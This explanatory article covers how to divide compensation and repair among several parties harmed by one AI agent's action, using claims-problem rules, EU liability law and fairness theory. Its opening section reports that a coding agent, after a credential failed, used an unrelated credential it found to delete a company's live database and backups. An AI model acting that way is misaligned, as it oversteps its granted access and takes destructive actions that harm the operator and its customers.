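# How to divide compensation and repair when one AI action harms several people

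## What is there to divide when one AI action harms several people?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, such as writing and running code, moving money or editing records. Many people often depend on the systems that one agent works on, so a single mistake can harm all of them, though rarely equally. The money, hours or skilled help available to put things right may not cover every loss, and someone then has to decide what each person receives. Courts, insurers and economists faced this problem long before AI, in bankruptcies, car crashes and mass drug injuries, and most of what we know about it comes from those cases.

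### The PocketOS deletion

Car rental businesses run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking on software from PocketOS, a small company. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted its live database in nine seconds. The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, described what had happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when a credential failed to match. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane had created that credential to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletion. The volume held both the live data and its backups, so both were lost. The newest copy Crane could reach was three months old.

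PocketOS lost three months of records and, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), more than 30 hours of service. Its customers, the rental businesses, had no record of the renters who arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment processor kept billing them, a problem Crane expected to take weeks to fix. The accounts include little about the renters beyond the fact that they turned up.

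Crane wrote all this before Railway restored the data. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Railway did so on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, taking up the case. Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again "with all their data."

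There is no sign that anyone received compensation, though somebody may have paid privately. Crane had contacted lawyers by Saturday, but neither he nor Railway nor the press coverage mentions a payment to PocketOS, a rental business or a renter. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) noted that Cursor and Anthropic had issued no statement about their part in the deletion.

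One repair served everybody here. When Railway restored the database, PocketOS got its records back and every rental business got its bookings, and no customer received less because another received more. The restoration could not make up for Saturday's hours of emergency work or any sales the rental businesses lost. If someone had offered a fixed sum for those losses, PocketOS and its customers would have had to split it. Not every deletion ends this well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, another agent wiped a finished television season that had taken months of work, and the show could not air.

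### Three claims and one fund

Nobody has published a dollar figure for the PocketOS losses, so an invented case is easier to work with. Suppose that one mistake by an agent costs a freelancer $10,000, a clinic $30,000 and a retailer $60,000, and that only $40,000 will ever be available to compensate them.

Each of the three is an *injured party*, a term that covers anyone whom the action left worse off, whether or not they use the agent. A *claim* is the amount of loss for which an injured party has a right to a remedy, and an injured party who puts in a claim becomes a *claimant*. The *fund* is the fixed sum available to meet all the claims. The *shortfall* is the amount by which the claims together exceed the fund:

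($10,000 + $30,000 + $60,000) − $40,000 = $60,000

A fund of $100,000 would pay all three claims in full. Any rule that spends the whole fund and pays nobody more than they lost would produce the same three payments, so nobody would have reason to argue about how to share it, though people could still argue about who should have paid into it.

With $40,000 in the fund, paying one claimant more means paying another less. The fund could pay the freelancer and the clinic in full and leave the retailer with nothing. It could give the retailer everything, which would still leave the retailer $20,000 short. Or it could pay everyone 40 cents on the dollar. All three divisions leave $60,000 of loss uncovered and differ only in who bears it.

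Counting only claimants, rather than everyone who was injured, can also hide a shortfall. If the retailer never files a claim, perhaps because nobody told it about the fund, the $40,000 exactly covers the other two claims. The fund then looks large enough, even though the retailer's $60,000 loss remains uncompensated.

### Who owes, how much, and who gets what

After an accident, people tend to confuse three questions: who owes a remedy, how much each injured party lost, and how to share a remedy that is too small. The answers are largely independent. In the three-party example, a court could hold one company responsible for all the harm, and the clinic would still not know whether to expect $30,000, $12,000 or nothing.

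The party that owes may be the developer that built the model or the agent, the *operator* (the business or person that deploys the agent and sets its rules), the user who gave the instruction, or several of these together, depending on fault, contract and country. Contracts can leave the loss with the user. For example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. In Europe, the main new law is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024), which makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of fault. It counts software and AI systems as products, and it treats both the developer and any firm that puts its own name on the product as manufacturers. It does not list an operator that only uses someone else's agent as a liable party, but an operator that substantially modifies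 the agent can be liable. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. People can still bring claims based on fault or contract under national law. A separate AI Liability Directive was withdrawn before it passed. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left with one member of the European Parliament, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament was split that same month over bringing such rules back.

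How much each party lost depends partly on which losses the law counts. The European Union directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death and injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and destruction of data that they do not use professionally. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any such injury or damage, does not by itself trigger liability. If the clinic and the retailer are companies, they can recover nothing under the directive. Neither can the freelancer, if the loss was client files or missed income, nor could PocketOS and its rental businesses. The claims in the three-party example would have to come from a contract or from national fault law.

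The size of a claim can also change within days. Under the directive, losing data does not automatically count as a material loss if the victim can recover it at no cost, for instance from a backup. On Saturday, PocketOS appeared to have lost three months of records, but by Sunday the loss was closer to a weekend of disruption. Anyone who had divided a fund on Saturday would have used the wrong claims, which is a reason to restore what was lost before calculating claims if the injured parties can wait. The three-party example leaves out this difficulty by using fixed figures.

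A company that deploys an agent can also be harmed by it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, lists PocketOS as the agent's deployer, and its summary also describes the disruption PocketOS suffered. PocketOS may owe its customers something for what happened on Saturday and also have a claim against Railway or Cursor. If the same fund had to cover both claims, the rental businesses could fairly ask whether the company that ran the agent should be paid from it alongside them.

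### What runs short, and what a remedy can consist of

Money is the most obvious thing that can run out, since a small operator may have little of it and an insurance policy pays only up to its limit. The European Union directive bars companies from limiting their liability to injured people by contract, and bars national law from setting a financial ceiling on it, but unlimited liability is worth little to victims when the company is bankrupt. The directive lets member states pay victims through compensation schemes when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably schemes that do not draw on public revenue.

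Repair time is also limited. On that Saturday Crane was rebuilding bookings by hand for many businesses and could not start with all of them at once. A rental desk with renters already at the counter benefits much more from help at nine in the morning than from help at five.

Expert attention also has to be divided, though it is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the accounts. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Once Cooper stepped in, recovery took half an hour. It is unclear when Cooper learned of the problem. Crane's post quotes an early reply from him on X, then complains that he had not responded publicly, and Crane later told his followers that Cooper acted the moment he found out. Either way, most of the delay seems to have been a wait for the right person to look. Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million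 views by the time Leib wrote about it, and a customer with no audience might have waited longer.

People can receive several forms of repair, and giving some of them to one person leaves no less for the others. Restoration puts back what was lost, as Railway did with the database. Payment makes up for what nobody can put back. An apology acknowledges the wrong, and the retailer can receive one even if the clinic already has. Prevention changes the system so that the same harm does not happen again. Abdelwahab explained that the command the agent used had deleted data immediately, and that Railway changed it so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours. That change protects every Railway customer but doesn't compensate anyone for the lost Saturday.

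*Remediation* covers everything done to put the harm right, both compensation in money and repair work. Money always has to be divided, but repair work has to be divided only when each injured party needs their own share of it, as with the bookings that Crane rebuilt by hand. An operator short of cash would do well to look first for a single repair that helps all the injured parties, since it shrinks every claim before anyone has to ration the fund.

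### How often any remedy follows

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often injured people get anything. It covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents that volunteers maintain. The researchers took 200 incidents in which someone had responded with more than words and sorted the responses by hand into ten kinds of action. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then read the summary and linked news articles for each incident and marked which of the ten had occurred.

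The party responsible made some public statement in 51% of the incidents. Only 15% led to what the study counts as a remedy, and only 65 incidents, about 6%, led to compensation. The 15% includes fines, criminal charges and dismissals, which punish whoever caused the harm but don't compensate the injured party. About 9% of all incidents, more than half of those counted as remedied, led to punishment without compensation.

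The 6% figure is also uncertain. When the researchers checked the model's labels for compensation against human ones, the two agreed in 16 of 20 test cases. They do not say whether the model missed compensation in the other four or reported compensation that did not occur. With only 65 positives among 1,060 incidents, a similar error rate could change the total substantially. The repository also relies mostly on news coverage, so a quiet refund or a confidential settlement would not show up. Restoration is not one of the ten categories of action, so a recovery like Railway's would be counted as "material" compensation or not at all. Some of the incidents, such as a photo filter that favored European features, caused no financial loss that anyone could claim. The figure is a share of incidents that made the news, so it does not estimate the chance that a person with a provable loss gets paid.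 It also predates most of the agents now in use.

Even allowing for all that, labeling errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 51% and 6%. Companies respond publicly to AI harm far more often than they are reported to pay for it.

The payments that Xiao and colleagues did find vary widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay one entrepreneur €3,800 over damaging autocomplete suggestions, while DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over its tipping practices. Only the DoorDash payment had to be divided among several people, and because the study counts incidents, it cannot show how much each class member received or what fraction of the loss that covered. It does report that companies and their lawyers mostly decided whether to give compensation, what form it took and who got it, and that the people harmed usually had little say.

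## Which rules divide a sum that cannot cover every loss?

Economists call a situation like the three-party example a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem. Its formal study began with a paper that O'Neill published in 1982, according to Thomson's survey *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014). The model has a fund E and a claim cᵢ for each claimant i, and the claims add up to at least E. A division gives each claimant an award xᵢ under two conditions:

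0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every claimant, and x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = E

A division of the fund pays out the whole fund, gives nobody more than their claim, and requires nobody to pay in. A rule picks one such division for every possible list of claims and every possible fund. In the example, the freelancer claims $10,000, the clinic $30,000 and the retailer $60,000, and the fund holds $40,000.

The model uses only the sizes of the claims and the fund. It leaves out how badly the freelancer needs the money and how easily the retailer can absorb the loss, and most of the moral argument is about those two things.

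### Four rules and their results

The *proportional rule* pays everyone the same percentage of their claim. If C is the sum of the claims, then

xᵢ = (E / C) × cᵢ

Here E / C is 40 / 100, so the awards are 4, 12 and 24. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes this as the most common rule in practice. As Schecter points out in *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (2012), this rule treats every dollar of debt as equally worthy of payment, whereas an equal split treats every creditor as equally worthy.

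*Constrained equal awards* starts from that equal split and adds a cap, so that nobody receives more than they lost:

xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λ), where λ is the number that makes the awards add up to E

An equal split of 40 would give each claimant 13.3, which is more than the freelancer lost. The freelancer therefore gets 10, and the other two claimants split the remaining 30 evenly, getting 15 each.

*Constrained equal losses* equalizes what people go without:

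xᵢ = max(0, cᵢ − μ), where μ is the number that makes the awards add up to E

The shortfall is 60, or 20 each, but the freelancer can lose at most 10. The freelancer therefore absorbs 10 and receives nothing. The clinic and the retailer absorb 25 each of the remaining 50, so the clinic receives 5 and the retailer receives 35.

The *Talmud rule* combines the two ideas and switches between them at half of the total claims:

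if E ≤ C / 2, xᵢ = min(cᵢ / 2, λ)

if E ≥ C / 2, xᵢ = cᵢ − min(cᵢ / 2, μ)

The fund of 40 is less than 50, which is half of the total claimed, so the first formula applies. It makes equal awards but caps each one at half the claim, which is 5 for the freelancer, 15 for the clinic and 30 for the retailer. An equal split would give the freelancer more than 5, so the freelancer gets 5. Splitting the remaining 35 equally would give the clinic 17.5, so the clinic gets 15 and the retailer gets the last 20.

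| Rule | Freelancer (lost $10,000) | Clinic (lost $30,000) | Retailer (lost $60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $4,000 (40%) | $12,000 (40%) | $24,000 (40%) |
| Constrained equal awards | $10,000 (100%) | $15,000 (50%) | $15,000 (25%) |
| Constrained equal losses | $0 (0%) | $5,000 (17%) | $35,000 (58%) |
| Talmud | $5,000 (50%) | $15,000 (50%) | $20,000 (33%) |

The choice of rule changes the freelancer's award by $10,000 and the retailer's by $20,000. If the three claimants voted between equal awards and equal losses, the result would depend largely on how their votes were weighted. Equal awards would win by two to one if each had one vote. If votes were proportional to claims, the retailer would hold 60% of them and could choose equal losses alone.

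### Where the Talmud rule comes from

The Talmud is a compendium of Jewish law, and its oldest layer dates from about the year 200. One passage concerns a man who dies with debts of 100, 200 and 300 and leaves too little to pay them all. The passage gives the division for three sizes of estate but doesn't explain the method.

| Estate | Creditor with a claim of 100 | Creditor with a claim of 200 | Creditor with a claim of 300 |
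|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The top row looks like an equal split and the bottom row looks proportional, but the middle row looks like neither. Commentators puzzled over the passage for centuries. Alfasi, an 11th-century Moroccan rabbi, wrote that his predecessors had discussed it at length without making sense of it. Maimonides, who codified Talmudic law in the 12th century, adopted constrained equal awards, which would split all three estates equally.

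In the 1980s two mathematicians at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, found the method in a different passage, as Schecter recounts. Two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and the Talmud awards them three-quarters and one-quarter. Rashi, a medieval French commentator, explained why: the person who claims half concedes the other half, so only half is in dispute, and the two split that half equally. For any two claimants, this contested garment principle gives claimant 1

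x₁ = max(E − c₂, 0) + ½ [E − max(E − c₁, 0) − max(E − c₂, 0)]

The first term is what claimant 2 concedes, and the second is half of whatever neither of them concedes.

Aumann and Maschler noticed that every pair of creditors in the table divides their joint award in exactly this way. When the estate is 200, the creditors with claims of 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The smaller creditor claims only 100 of that and so concedes 25 to the larger, who concedes nothing. They split the other 100 equally and end up with 50 and 75, as in the table. Aumann and Maschler then proved that for any claims and any estate, exactly one division passes this test for every pair, and it is the one the Talmud rule gives.

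The three-party example also passes. The clinic and the retailer receive 35 together. The clinic concedes the 5 above its claim of 30, and they split the remaining 30 equally, so the clinic gets 15 and the retailer gets 20.

The political scientist Marek Kaminski used connected glasses to show why only one division works. Each glass represents a claim and has half its volume in a lower bowl and half in an upper bowl, joined by a thin stem. All the glasses are the same height, and a tube connects them at the bottom. When someone pours in the fund, the liquid rises to the same level in every glass, and any two glasses split their combined liquid as the contested garment rule would. Raising the level in one glass raises it in all of them, which takes more liquid, so each size of fund has only one level and one division.

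Because the Talmud rule switches at half, a small claimant's award can stay the same while the fund grows. In the three-party example, the freelancer's award reaches $5,000 when the fund reaches $15,000, and stays there until the fund passes $85,000. Every dollar added between those amounts goes to the clinic and the retailer. The freelancer gets more than under proportional division when the fund is below half of the total claims, and less when it is above half. A fund of $60,000, for example, would give the freelancer $6,000 under proportional division but $5,000 under the Talmud rule.

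Aumann and Maschler suggested a rationale based on another Talmudic principle, that more than half is like the whole. A creditor who can expect less than half of a debt has more or less written it off, so any payment feels like a gain. A creditor who can expect more than half is counting on full payment and notices any shortfall. This is a reasonable guess about creditors, but it is less convincing for a clinic that never chose to lend anyone money. The garment analogy is also loose. An equal split hedges against a false claim when two people holding a garment cannot both be right, but there may be no false claim to hedge against here, since the clinic and the retailer can both have valid claims.

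### Averaging over every order of payment

Another way to divide the fund is to pay claimants in full, in the order they arrive, until the money runs out. This is unfair to whoever arrives last. O'Neill's *random arrival rule* removes the luck by giving each claimant the average of what they would receive across all possible orders, of which there are six with three claimants.

| Order of payment | Freelancer | Clinic | Retailer |
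|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer, clinic, retailer | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Freelancer, retailer, clinic | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Clinic, freelancer, retailer | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Clinic, retailer, freelancer | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Retailer, freelancer, clinic | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Retailer, clinic, freelancer | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The averages match the Talmud rule exactly, but only because of the numbers in this example. For the Talmud's estate of 200, random arrival gives 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓, while the Talmud gives 50, 75 and 75. The two rules always agree when there are two claimants, according to *Package {ClaimsProblems}* (Sánchez Rodríguez, Núñez Lugilde and colleagues, 2025), the manual for a free program that computes about a dozen division rules. With more claimants, listing the orders by hand soon becomes impractical, since ten claimants can arrive in 3,628,800 orders.

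Both rules also correspond to solutions in game theory, the mathematics of strategic and cooperative choice. Suppose that any group of claimants can count on whatever would remain after everyone outside the group was paid in full. The clinic and the retailer can then count on 30, which is 40 minus the freelancer's 10. The freelancer and the retailer can count on 10. No other pair or single claimant can count on anything. A group's surplus is what it receives beyond the amount it can count on. A solution called the nucleolus makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If the freelancer receives x, the freelancer's surplus is x and the surplus of the other two is (40 − x) − 30, or 10 − x. The smaller of these is largest when x is 5. The same reasoning gives the clinic 15 and leaves 20 for the retailer, which is the Talmud division. Sánchez Rodríguez and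 colleagues note that the Talmud rule and the nucleolus coincide in general, and that random arrival corresponds to the Shapley value, which gives each player their average contribution over all orders of joining.

### Properties that separate the rules

Each rule has some logic behind it, so theorists compare them by listing properties a good rule might have and checking which rules have them. The file *R/axioms.R* from the same program covers 48 properties, though the comparison depends mostly on a few of them.

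*Equal treatment of equals* requires that two claimants with the same claim receive the same award. All five rules above satisfy this requirement, but paying people in the order they file does not.

A rule is *consistent* if, when some claimants take their awards and leave, applying it again to the remaining claimants and money changes nobody's award. Suppose the freelancer leaves with $4,000 under the proportional rule. The remaining $36,000, divided in proportion to claims of $30,000 and $60,000, still gives $12,000 and $24,000. Constrained equal awards, constrained equal losses and the Talmud rule are also consistent, but random arrival is not. In the Talmud's estate of 200, the creditor with a claim of 300 would leave with 83⅓, and 116⅔ would remain for the other two. Applying random arrival again would give them 50 and 66⅔, although it first gave them 33⅓ and 83⅓. An administrator who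 used random arrival, closed some files early and recalculated the rest would therefore move money between the remaining claimants for no reason they could see.

A *self-dual* rule divides a shortfall as it would divide a fund of the same size, so the result is the same whether people share out the money or the losses. In the three-party example, the shortfall is 60. The Talmud rule leaves the claimants short by 5, 15 and 40, the same amounts it would pay them from a fund of 60. The proportional rule and random arrival are also self-dual. Constrained equal awards leaves the claimants short by 0, 15 and 45, which is how constrained equal losses would divide a fund of 60. Each of these two rules divides losses as the other divides awards, so choosing between them means deciding whether awards or losses should be equal.

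*Claims truncation invariance* requires a rule to ignore any part of a claim that exceeds the whole fund, since the fund could never pay it. Suppose the retailer had lost $600,000 instead of $60,000. Under constrained equal awards, the Talmud rule and random arrival, the payments would not change. Under the proportional rule, the freelancer's award would drop from $4,000 to $625 and the clinic's from $12,000 to $1,875. Constrained equal losses would give the retailer the entire fund. The property keeps a very large claim from crowding out small ones, and it limits what anyone can gain by inflating an already large claim. But the retailer could fairly object that a rule should not treat a loss of $600,000 the same as a loss of $60,000.

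Small claimants may also want a guaranteed minimum. One proposal gives each of n claimants at least 1/n of their claim, with any claim larger than the fund counted as equal to the fund. In the three-party example, the minimum is about $3,333 for the freelancer, $10,000 for the clinic and $13,333 for the retailer. Constrained equal awards, the Talmud rule and random arrival always meet this minimum. The proportional rule meets it here, but would not if the retailer's loss grew to $600,000. Constrained equal losses fails even in the original example, because it gives the freelancer nothing.

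Claimants can work out in advance whether the two equalizing rules will give them full payment or nothing. Under constrained equal awards, a claimant is paid in full if the fund could cover every claim once all larger claims were reduced to the size of theirs. For the freelancer, that means three claims of $10,000, which a fund of $40,000 covers. Under constrained equal losses, a claimant receives nothing if the amounts by which larger claims exceed theirs add up to at least the fund. The other two claims exceed the freelancer's by $20,000 and $50,000, a total of $70,000, so the freelancer receives nothing. In a large group with a few very large losses, many people with modest losses would also receive nothing under this rule.

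| Property | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud | Random arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-duality | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claims truncation invariance | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Floor of 1/n of the capped claim | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same result in instalments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

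Some combinations of properties allow only one rule. Thomson reports that the Talmud rule is the only consistent rule that is self-dual and respects the floor. Constrained equal awards is the only rule that makes full payment whenever the test above is met and also gives coherent results when a fund shrinks. Young showed in 1988 that the proportional rule is the only self-dual rule that gives coherent results when a fund changes size, and *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) restates this result. No rule can therefore have every property in the table, because self-duality and coherent instalments together require proportional division, which does not ignore the excess part of a claim.

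### When the fund arrives in instalments

Money for victims may arrive in stages. An insurer might pay $40,000 now, and a lawsuit might bring in another $20,000 next year. The simplest procedure is to divide the first payment, subtract each person's share from their claim, and use the same rule to divide the second payment according to what each person is still owed. A rule satisfies *composition up* if this procedure gives each person the same total as dividing the full $60,000 at once.

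The Talmud rule fails this test. It divides the first $40,000 into $5,000, $15,000 and $20,000, which leaves $5,000, $15,000 and $40,000 unpaid. It then divides the next $20,000 among those unpaid claims as $2,500, $7,500 and $10,000, bringing the totals to $7,500, $22,500 and $30,000. A single payment of $60,000 would have been divided into $5,000, $15,000 and $40,000, so paying in instalments costs the retailer $10,000.

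*Composition down* covers the opposite case, in which the fund turns out to be smaller than expected. Suppose an administrator promises awards based on a fund of $60,000, finds only $40,000, and divides it using the promised awards as the new claims. The Talmud rule would then pay $2,500, $7,500 and $30,000, whereas dividing $40,000 by the original claims would pay $5,000, $15,000 and $20,000. This time the retailer gets $10,000 more. Proportional division, equal awards and equal losses avoid both problems.

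An administrator can avoid the instalment problem by keeping the original claims on file, recalculating everyone's total each time money arrives, and paying the difference. Under the Talmud rule, the second payment would then go entirely to the retailer. Nobody would have to return money, because no claimant's award falls when the fund grows. Someone would need to keep good records for as long as money keeps arriving.

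Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, worked out exactly which rules pass both tests. The question came up on futures exchanges, where a sharp price move can leave losing traders unable to pay the winners. Moulin had shown in 2000 that only three rules combine equal treatment, consistency and both composition properties if multiplying every amount by the same factor must multiply every award by that factor. The three are proportional division, equal awards and equal losses. Chambers conjectured in 2006 that the same three would be the only ones even without the condition about scale. Schlegel proved this wrong, using proof ideas that came from Anthropic and OpenAI models, by finding a continuous family of rules that connects the three. For a parameter θ other than zero, each award solves

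(e^(θxᵢ) − 1) / θ = λ × (e^(θcᵢ) − 1) / θ

where λ is again the number that makes the awards add up to E. As θ approaches zero, the rule becomes proportional. Very negative values approach equal awards, and very positive values approach equal losses. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the three-party example works out as follows:

| θ | Freelancer | Clinic | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (equal awards) | 10 | 15 | 15 |
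| −0.05 | 6.0 | 14.3 | 19.7 |
| 0 (proportional) | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 28.7 |
| +∞ (equal losses) | 0 | 5 | 35 |

A fund using this family of rules can adjust θ to lean a little toward small claimants while keeping its instalments coherent, but the result then depends on the absolute size of the claims. With θ at −0.05, claims of $100, $300 and $600 against a fund of $400 would each get almost exactly 40 cents on the dollar, while the same rule visibly favors the freelancer when the amounts are 100 times larger. People may want this if small losses aren't worth much redistribution. But someone still has to choose θ, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one value over another.

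If equal treatment of equals is not required, Schlegel's result also allows priority classes, in which a higher class receives full payment before a lower class gets anything. If the clinic had priority, it would take its full $30,000. The freelancer and the retailer would split the remaining $10,000 proportionally, receiving about $1,400 and $8,600.

### Claims with a history

None of these rules accounts for earlier accidents, so if the same people suffer repeated shortfalls, the same person might lose out every time. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding each claimant's earlier unpaid losses to their present claim and applying an ordinary rule to the totals. Nobody may receive more than their present claim, so any excess goes to the others in equal amounts, up to the size of their own present claims.

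Suppose the freelancer was left $20,000 short after an earlier accident and the other two were not. The adjusted claims are $30,000 for the freelancer, $30,000 for the clinic and $60,000 for the retailer. Dividing the $40,000 in proportion to these claims gives the freelancer $10,000, the clinic $10,000 and the retailer $20,000. The freelancer recovers the whole present loss, but the clinic gets $2,000 less and the retailer $4,000 less than under ordinary proportional division, to make up for a shortfall that neither of them caused.

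The method keeps some properties of the rule it starts from. Equal claimants with equal histories still receive equal awards, nobody loses when the fund grows, and the 1/n floor still holds if the original rule had it. But the method can lose consistency, self-duality and coherent instalments. In the example, if the freelancer's earlier shortfall had been $50,000, the adjusted claims would be 60, 30 and 60 (in thousands of dollars), and proportional division would give 16, 8 and 16. The freelancer can take only 10, so the spare 6 is split equally between the clinic and the retailer, for final awards of 10, 11 and 19. Because the freelancer was already being paid in full, the larger grievance only moves $1,000 from the retailer to the clinic. If the freelancer left and the other two divided the remaining $30,000 by the same method, they would get 10 and 20 instead of 11 and 19, so the method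 is not consistent.

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues show that their method is the only one that meets two conditions. First, any two claimants who are not paid in full must get the same adjustment to what the ordinary rule would give them on the adjusted claims. Second, a claimant whom the adjustment lifts to full payment must not gain more from it than those who are still short. The equal dollar adjustment moves the $1,000, so anyone who finds that transfer hard to defend has reason to doubt the first condition. The model also assumes that the same group faces every shortfall, which could be true of an operator's regular customers but not of strangers harmed in a single accident.

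## Which division is fair, by argument and by experiment?

The freelancer in the three-party example receives anything from nothing to $10,000, depending on the rule. All the rules are mathematically coherent, so choosing between them takes a moral argument, and two old ideas about justice lead to different choices.

*Corrective justice* concerns what a wrongdoer owes to the person they wronged. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that only the harm matters in law and the two parties are equals, so it makes no difference whether a good man has cheated a bad man or the other way round. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib developed this view into a theory of private law in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995). He argues that a lawsuit connects one person who did a wrong with one who suffered it, and that facts unrelated to the wrong, such as how rich either of them is, are irrelevant.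 Jules Coleman's *Risks and Wrongs* (1992) describes a duty to repair the wrongful losses for which one is responsible. On both accounts, the freelancer has a claim to $10,000 and the retailer to $60,000, whatever their circumstances.

*Distributive justice* concerns how to share something among several people. One common view is that a scarce remedy should go where need is greatest, as an emergency room treats the sickest patient first. Suppose after the accident the freelancer has $5,000 left, the clinic $100,000 and the retailer $500,000. If each dollar goes to whoever has the least money among those with unpaid claims, the freelancer gets $10,000, the clinic gets $30,000 and the retailer gets nothing.

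Corrective justice settles the size of each claim but not how to divide a shortfall. The operator owes the three parties more than the $40,000 available. The freelancer and the retailer have not wronged each other, so neither owes the other anything. The most natural extension is the proportional rule, since it treats every dollar of debt alike, but using it is already a step into distributive justice. *Against the proportionality principle* (Gaertner, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) traces the rule to Aristotle's remark that what is just is what is proportional, which comes from his discussion of distribution, not of correction. Aristotle meant proportional to merit, and he added that people disagree about what merit is. An administrator has the same problem, since shares could be proportional to loss or to need.

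None of the standard rules takes need into account. Constrained equal awards favors small claims, but people with small claims are not always poor. If the freelancer were a rich hobbyist and the retailer a family shop about to close, the rule would still pay the hobbyist in full and the shop 25 cents on the dollar.

### Claims in proportion to their strength

The philosopher John Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness", which Piller explains and defends in *Treating Broome Fairly*, offers a way to connect the two ideas. For Broome, a reason to give someone a good is a claim only if it is a duty owed to that person. Someone who needs an onion for dinner has no claim on most people who have onions, but might have one on a neighbor they have helped. Fairness, on this view, requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims must be treated equally.

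Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. If the operator burned the $40,000, it would treat the three claimants perfectly fairly, because each would receive the same percentage of their claim, zero. Burning the money would still be wrong, but Broome attributes this to a separate requirement that claims be satisfied. Piller argues that critics have often missed this separation. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* lists several philosophers who disagree with Broome and think fairness should also include a non-comparative part.

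Broome's main argument for the theory is that it explains why lotteries can be fair. When two people have equal claims to something indivisible, a lottery gives them equal chances, which is fairer than handing it to one of them. It is second best, because one of them ends up with nothing. Children sometimes recognize this when they would rather the family stayed at home on Sunday than let a sibling win the draw for where to go. If the claims are unequal, Broome would weight the odds. Critics object that nobody can measure the strength of claims precisely enough to set those odds, and Sharadin replies that this doesn't undermine Broome's account of what fairness requires. A fund can usually avoid lotteries because money divides easily. It might need one if a partial payment were useless, for example if the freelancer could do nothing with $4,000 toward a $10,000 repair.

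The theory leaves open what makes one claim stronger than another. Piller's example is whether young patients should come before old ones. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger, but if they have a claim to medical treatment, the two claims are equal. Similarly, being poor may make the freelancer's claim much stronger if it is a claim to be able to keep working, but not if it is a claim to $10,000.

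It therefore helps to separate a claim's strength from its amount, as *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* does. One simple method is to multiply each claim by a weight and divide the fund in proportion to the results. The table shows how the shares change as the weight on the freelancer's claim increases and the other two claims stay the same.

| Weight of each dollar the freelancer lost | Freelancer | Clinic | Retailer |
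|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | $4,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Double | $7,273 | $10,909 | $21,818 |
| Triple | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Tripling the weight pays the freelancer in full and costs the retailer $4,000, a fifteenth of its loss. Someone who believes in strict corrective justice would use the first row, while someone who thinks compensation should take need into account would use a lower row and have to defend the weight they picked.

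### The worse off, and the many who lost little

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for such weights in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a small benefit to the poorest person, so the view doesn't require giving the poorest person everything. It does favor paying the freelancer more than 40 cents on the dollar.

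The retailer could object that the accident did not make the freelancer poor, and that an accident fund is an odd place to correct for poverty. But neither of them caused the shortfall, so every rule makes someone bear a loss they did nothing to deserve. Proportional division makes the freelancer, who has only $5,000, bear $6,000 of the shortfall.

The priority view is also about people, but two of the three claimants are organizations. The clinic's loss might fall on patients whose appointments it cancels, and the retailer's on shareholders or on staff whose hours it cuts. An administrator who compared only the claimants' bank balances could easily help the wrong people.

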